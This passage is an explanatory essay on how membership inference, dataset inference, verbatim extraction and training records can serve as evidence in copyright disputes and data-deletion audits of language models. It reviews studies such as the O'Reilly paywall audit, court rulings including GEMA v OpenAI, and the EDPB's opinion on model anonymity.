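A close reference model might substitute for the missing models. In the OLMo 2 experiment, a model trained by the same recipe with the data in a different order worked almost as well as the exact counterfactual, but this was possible because the developer had published its data and recipe. A publisher with the same access could search the data for its books instead. For a closed model, a court might order the developer to hand over an earlier version or train a suitable reference model.

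Civil courts often ask only whether a claim is more likely true than false, so a publisher might also argue that a false positive rate of 1% or even 5% could be good enough. The publisher would still need a trustworthy estimate of that rate. Without one, a membership result on an ordinary text is weak evidence on its own, though it may justify a request to see the training records.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof. One uses planted random texts, and its error rate is known because the publisher controls how the texts are drawn. Another uses text that the publisher has a language model write, favouring words from a secret, randomly chosen list. Models trained on such text show traces of the same preference, which can be detectable even if only 5% of their training text carries the mark. This method is of little use to novelists who write their own books, because it needs a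 language model to write the text.

The third kind is verbatim extraction, in which the model reproduces a long passage that the prompt does not contain. If all plausible continuations are about equally likely, the chance of a false match is at most roughly

number of prompts tried / number of plausible outputs

Suppose a passage has 50 tokens, with two equally plausible choices for each. There are then 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible passages, so someone who tried 1,000 prompts would have about a one in a trillion chance of producing the disputed passage by luck. This calculation does not work for predictable text, such as a list of numbers or a standard legal notice. Extraction also cannot show which copy of the text the developer used, because near-copies exist.

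The objection is weaker when the developer takes part in the deletion audit, because it knows what it trained on and can train smaller models with and without similar texts. Zhang and colleagues agree that membership inference is sound when researchers control the training in this way.

### Dataset inference for a whole catalogue

Maini and colleagues take advantage of the greater power of attacks on collections in dataset inference, which tests whether a developer trained on a whole set of texts. An author supplies published texts that the developer may have used, and comparable private texts that it could not have used. A trusted third party then runs the test:

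1. Divide both sets into two parts, A and B.
2. Compute 52 membership scores for every text in part A. Many are variants of the same few attacks.
3. Fit a linear regression that finds the weighted combination of scores that best separates the published texts from the private ones.
4. Apply those weights to part B, which gives each text a single score.
5. Use a t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages, to check whether the published texts look more like members.

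The regression is useful because different attacks work on different kinds of text, and testing on part B guards against overfitting.

Maini and colleagues repeat the procedure with ten random divisions and combine the ten p-values as

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

This rule is cautious, because even if every division gives a p-value of 0.01, the combined value is about 0.096, just under the threshold of 0.1.

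Maini and colleagues tested the method on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model with the 20 parts of the Pile, whose training and held-out texts were split at random. With 1,000 texts, the method detected the training data in all 20 parts, often with extremely small p-values. For more than half the parts, about 100 texts were enough. When they compared two groups of held-out texts, the method raised no false alarms.

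Those checks for false alarms used only 500 texts per group, so they were less sensitive to small differences than the main tests. Twenty checks are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. The larger problem is that a real author rarely has a random sample of unpublished work.

Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) showed in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* that dataset inference can produce false positives. They shuffled one blogger's posts and divided them into three groups. They fine-tuned a Pythia model on the first group, then used dataset inference to compare the second group with the third. The model had trained on neither, but the test identified the second group as training data in all five versions of the experiment, with p-values of 0.002 or less.

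A blind classifier could barely tell those two groups apart, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.59. The groups still differed because each post had its own subject. Zhao, Maini and colleagues took 5 to 25 passages from each post, and passages from the same post resemble each other, so a t-test that treats every passage as independent will give p-values that are too small. Similarly, a publisher with six novels has only six independent works, even if it cuts them into thousands of passages.

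When an audit lacks comparison texts, researchers can generate them. They train a text generator on part of the author's work and have it write new endings for other passages. They then train one classifier to separate real from generated text using the words alone, and another that also uses membership scores from the suspect model. If the second classifier does better, they attribute the improvement to the suspect model having been trained on the author's work.

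In their experiments, this method detected training data with few false positives. But the suspect model's scores might also help the second classifier recognise machine-written text, even if the model never trained on the author's work. GPT-4 paraphrases of the texts had worked badly for a related reason. A blind classifier separated them from the originals with an AUC of 0.99, partly because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover".

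### The O'Reilly books as a worked audit

O'Reilly Media, a publisher of technical books, makes the start of each chapter and all of chapters one and four freely available, and keeps the rest behind a paywall. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) tested whether OpenAI's models recognised the paywalled text, which OpenAI had not licensed at the time. The researchers disclose that co-author O'Reilly is the publisher's chief executive and that the O'Reilly Foundation paid for part of the work.

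Rosenblat and colleagues used an attack called DE-COP, a multiple-choice quiz. Each question gives the model a passage of about 120 words alongside three paraphrases by another language model, and the model has to pick the original. The quiz repeats each question with the options in all 24 possible orders, because models tend to favour certain positions. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. They averaged the results for each book, then compared books published before the model's training cutoff with later ones.

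| Model | Training cutoff | Correct answers on later books | AUC on paywalled text | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | 31% | 0.54 | 0.28–0.77 |
| GPT-4o Mini | October 2023 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.28–0.83 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 78% | 0.82 | 0.60–0.96 |

The AUC of 0.82 for GPT-4o comes from 19 earlier books and only five later ones. It means the earlier book scored higher in about 78 of the 95 possible pairs.

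The quiz avoids some date differences, because a passage and its paraphrases mention the same people, products and years. But the AUC still compares older books with newer ones. GPT-4o identified the original 78% of the time in books published after its cutoff, so it can often recognise human writing without having trained on it. If the older books were easier for some other reason, such as their subject or style, the higher accuracy on them would look like evidence of training.

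Rosenblat and colleagues checked for this problem by running the same quiz, on the same books, on GPT-4o Mini, which has the same cutoff. It scored close to chance. This is evidence against a simple date effect, although a smaller model may also be worse at detecting differences in style. They also repeated the analysis with false cutoff dates before October 2023. The AUC for individual passages was between 0.53 and 0.58 at the false dates and 0.635 at the real one. A higher AUC at the real date is what training on the books would produce, but the confidence interval there ran from 0.504 to 0.750, so the difference could be chance.

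They also shuffled the labels "earlier" and "later" among the books 5,000 times, and 1.4% of the shuffles gave an AUC of 0.82 or more. That was the lowest of nine such percentages, from three models and three selections of text. Correcting only for the three models would raise it to about 4%. Shuffling also cannot rule out a date effect, because it relies on the older and newer books being otherwise alike.

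Some false dates after the real cutoff gave higher AUCs than the real one. Rosenblat and colleagues found that O'Reilly had released parts of two of the five later books before October 2023, so GPT-4o may have trained on some of their text. Excluding one of these two books raised the model's AUC on all passages from 0.79 to 0.86. Including them probably made the original estimate too low, but excluding both leaves only three books that the model definitely could not have trained on.

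The paywall itself had no clear effect. Over whole books, the AUC was 0.82 for paywalled text and 0.64 for free text. But when Rosenblat and colleagues compared passages immediately on either side of the paywall, the AUC was 0.74 for the paywalled passages and 0.80 for the free ones, and the difference was not significant. The quiz also could not show how OpenAI might have obtained the text. All the tested books were in LibGen, a library of pirated works, and some passages may have appeared elsewhere online.

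The study is moderate evidence that GPT-4o trained on some of these books, but it does not identify which ones. A useful check would be to give the same quiz to an equally capable model whose developer can show that the model was not trained on any of them. If that model also did better on the older books, the result for GPT-4o would no longer suggest that it had trained on them.

### When the accused has paraphrased the data

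An accused developer may also have rewritten the disputed texts before training. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, describe such a dispute as a protocol with three parties. The prosecutor, who has a text and can query the model, uses an attack's score to argue that the developer trained on the text. The accused controls the training data and may have paraphrased it. The judge cannot see the data and has to decide whether the score exceeds a fixed threshold.

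They argue that a reliable attack should give nearly the same score to any two texts with the same meaning. To test this, they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three passes on either the originals or paraphrases of five kinds of text, then ran the attacks on the original wording. The table shows results for the models fine-tuned with LoRA, averaged over the five kinds of text. The reference-model attack was the strongest they tried.

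| Training data | Loss attack, AUC | Reference-model attack, AUC | Reference-model attack, TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 0.67 | 0.88 | 17% |
| Paraphrases | 0.57 | 0.71 | 6% |
| More heavily altered paraphrases | 0.53 | 0.60 | 2% |

A blind classifier scored between 0.50 and 0.53, so date or source differences do not explain these results. When Ertan and colleagues fine-tuned all of the model's weights, paraphrasing weakened the attacks less, and they still reached AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8.

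Ertan and colleagues conclude that membership inference is insufficient on its own as evidence in copyright disputes. Their experiment is mainly a reason to distrust negative results. Paraphrasing lowers the chance of detecting a text the developer used, but it does not make the attack more likely to flag a text the developer never used in any form. A positive result from an attack with a well-measured false positive rate of 1% would still be evidence that the developer used the text in some form.

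They also report that models trained on paraphrases kept the knowledge in the texts. In their test, however, the model scored 47.8 before fine-tuning, 49.5 after training on the original texts and 52.8 after training on the paraphrases. Because training on the original texts raised the score by only 1.7 points, the test is weak evidence of what the models learned from them.

The meaning of a failed attack here also depends on the claim. If a model trained only on paraphrases of a text, it did not train on the exact text, so a negative answer about that text is correct. But the developer may have copied the original to paraphrase it, and only the developer's records could show this. Copyright generally protects an author's expression rather than the underlying facts, so a court would also have to decide how much of that expression the paraphrases kept.

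### What courts have relied on

Courts have decided prominent cases without membership inference. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US court ruled in 2025 that training on the authors' books was lawful. Ertan and colleagues note that the court relied on documents and Anthropic's admissions, and considered no technical analysis of the model's behaviour.

Reproduced text was central in *GEMA v OpenAI*. GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, sued over the lyrics of nine songs. The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) recorded in its November 2025 judgment that the lyrics had been in OpenAI's training data. GEMA's lawyers had switched off web search and asked OpenAI's chatbot simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and its answers contained altered versions of the lyrics.

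The court held that it could establish memorisation by comparing the original lyrics with the model's output for such simple prompts. According to PwC's summary, the court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. It also held that memorised lyrics inside the model are copies under German law, even though they are spread over its weights.

The Munich judgment notes that researchers without access to the training data can combine measures such as perplexity to establish whether an output contains memorised text, a method close to membership inference. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* also quotes a statement that the probabilities of memorised tokens were "often close to 100%". Such figures help show that a model can reproduce a text, but they do not by themselves show how a model trained without that text would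 behave.

Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists OpenAI's appeal as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The order under appeal forbids OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in its models. If OpenAI used unlearning to comply, and GEMA's original prompts no longer produced the lyrics, that would not prove that the lyrics were gone from the models.

The High Court in London decided *Getty Images v Stability AI* a week before the Munich judgment. Stability AI accepted that it had trained its image generator on at least some of Getty's photographs, so the court did not need a membership test to establish use. Getty dropped its claim about the training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. The judge then held that the model was not an infringing copy because its weights did not store the photographs.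 She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* describes the London ruling as leaving key issues unresolved.

In July 2026, the Munich court also ordered the developer of a music-generating model to stop copying several musical works for training, including training in the United States. Such an order applies to the copying whether or not the finished model can reproduce the works, so training records are more direct evidence of compliance than any test of the model.

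### What data-protection regulators ask

European data-protection law applies to a model only if the model contains or outputs personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), advises national regulators on when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. Two things must both be very unlikely:

- Someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model.
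- Someone obtains such data from the model's answers, intentionally or not.

The likelihood of each must be "insignificant" for every person concerned, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. An average over everyone in the training data is therefore not enough. The opinion gives no percentage for "insignificant", but it says regulators should consider attackers with direct access to the model as well as those who can only query it.

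The EDPB says membership inference may be possible in realistic scenarios, and cites the paper that introduced LiRA and the one by Zhang and colleagues. A successful attack could by itself reveal personal information, as in the example of the hospital's patients. But the opinion does not treat a failed attack as proof of anonymity. Regulators should review the developer's documentation, including how it limited the personal data it collected and how well the model resists attacks. The developer has to provide enough evidence to convince them.

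This standard differs from the usual definition of unlearning. A model retrained without Palmer's article might still give her address because the website's version had stayed in the data, and it would then not be anonymous. Conversely, a model could differ detectably from a retrained one without revealing anything about her.

The opinion gives developers a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous. The EDPB considers that if a developer trained a model unlawfully on personal data but then made it truly anonymous, data-protection law would not apply to the model's later operation, as long as that operation does not itself process personal data. A regulator that accepted a weak membership test as proof of anonymity could therefore let a developer keep using a model that still contains the data.

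### A publisher alleging use

Suppose Fenwick Press publishes 300 cookbooks and believes that a developer trained a language model on them without permission. The developer denies it. Fenwick must prove different things depending on what it alleges.

The developer's records are the best evidence for a claim that it copied the books. A court-appointed expert could search the original downloads, the filtered training data and any rewritten versions for several distinctive passages from each book. Matching files, together with download logs and a record of which files went into the training run, would establish that the developer copied the books, whereas passages alone might have come from reviews or other websites.

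Finding nothing would be good evidence for the developer only if the records were complete. The expert should check that the same search finds books that the developer admits using. The developer should also have made a tamper-evident record of the dataset before the dispute, so that it could not remove Fenwick's books undetected afterwards. Missing records would not prove that the developer used the books, but the court could ask why it had deleted the records.

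To show that the model can reproduce the recipes, Fenwick needs long, distinctive passages that the model produces from short prompts with web search switched off. Fenwick should also disclose every prompt it tried. Ingredient lists are poor evidence because many recipes share them, but a model is much less likely to match a page of an author's anecdotes by chance. Fenwick would not need the training records to prove this claim, but it would need them to show which edition the developer copied.

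If Fenwick had planted a different random string in each of its electronic books, unusually high ranks for many of those strings would be strong evidence that text from the files had reached the training data. Without planted strings, Fenwick could use a catalogue test to support a request for the developer's records. It should count each book, not each passage, as one observation. If the comparison books are closely matched and several blind classifiers find no difference, a strong test result would make the request reasonable. That result should not decide the case while the developer still has records that an expert could inspect.

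### A person checking a deletion request

Palmer first needs to know what the developer has deleted. The developer should give an auditor the entry for her article in its training index and show that it has removed the article from every dataset it will use again. The auditor should also search for near-copies, including the website's version. The developer can keep a digital fingerprint of the article to avoid collecting it again, but should also search for her name and address, because a small edit to the article can change its fingerprint completely.

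Deleting these files does not change the existing model. If Palmer wants proof that the model no longer depends on the article, the developer could retrain it without the article or any of its near-copies, either from scratch or from a version saved before the article was first used in training. Verified records of the data and the training run would then be enough, and the auditor would not need a membership test, except perhaps to look for mistakes in the records. If the developer used inexact unlearning instead, a proof that the article's remaining influence is limited would be enough only if it applied to this model and the limit was tight. No such proof is currently practical for a large language model.

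The developer will therefore probably offer test results. A useful report would show how well the developer's unlearning method worked on similar articles that an outside party had planted, including how often the attack detected them before unlearning. It would also include the results of asking the model for Palmer's address in many ways and, if outsiders can obtain the weights, of fine-tuning it on other people's addresses. These tests could justify saying that the auditor tried seriously to recover her address and failed, but not that the model had forgotten the article.

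If Palmer mainly wants to stop strangers from learning where she lives, the developer can also block the address in the chatbot's answers while it prepares a retrained model. The block would protect her from people who use the chatbot, but not from anyone who has the weights. The developer should tell her whether it has released the weights and when it will stop using the old model.
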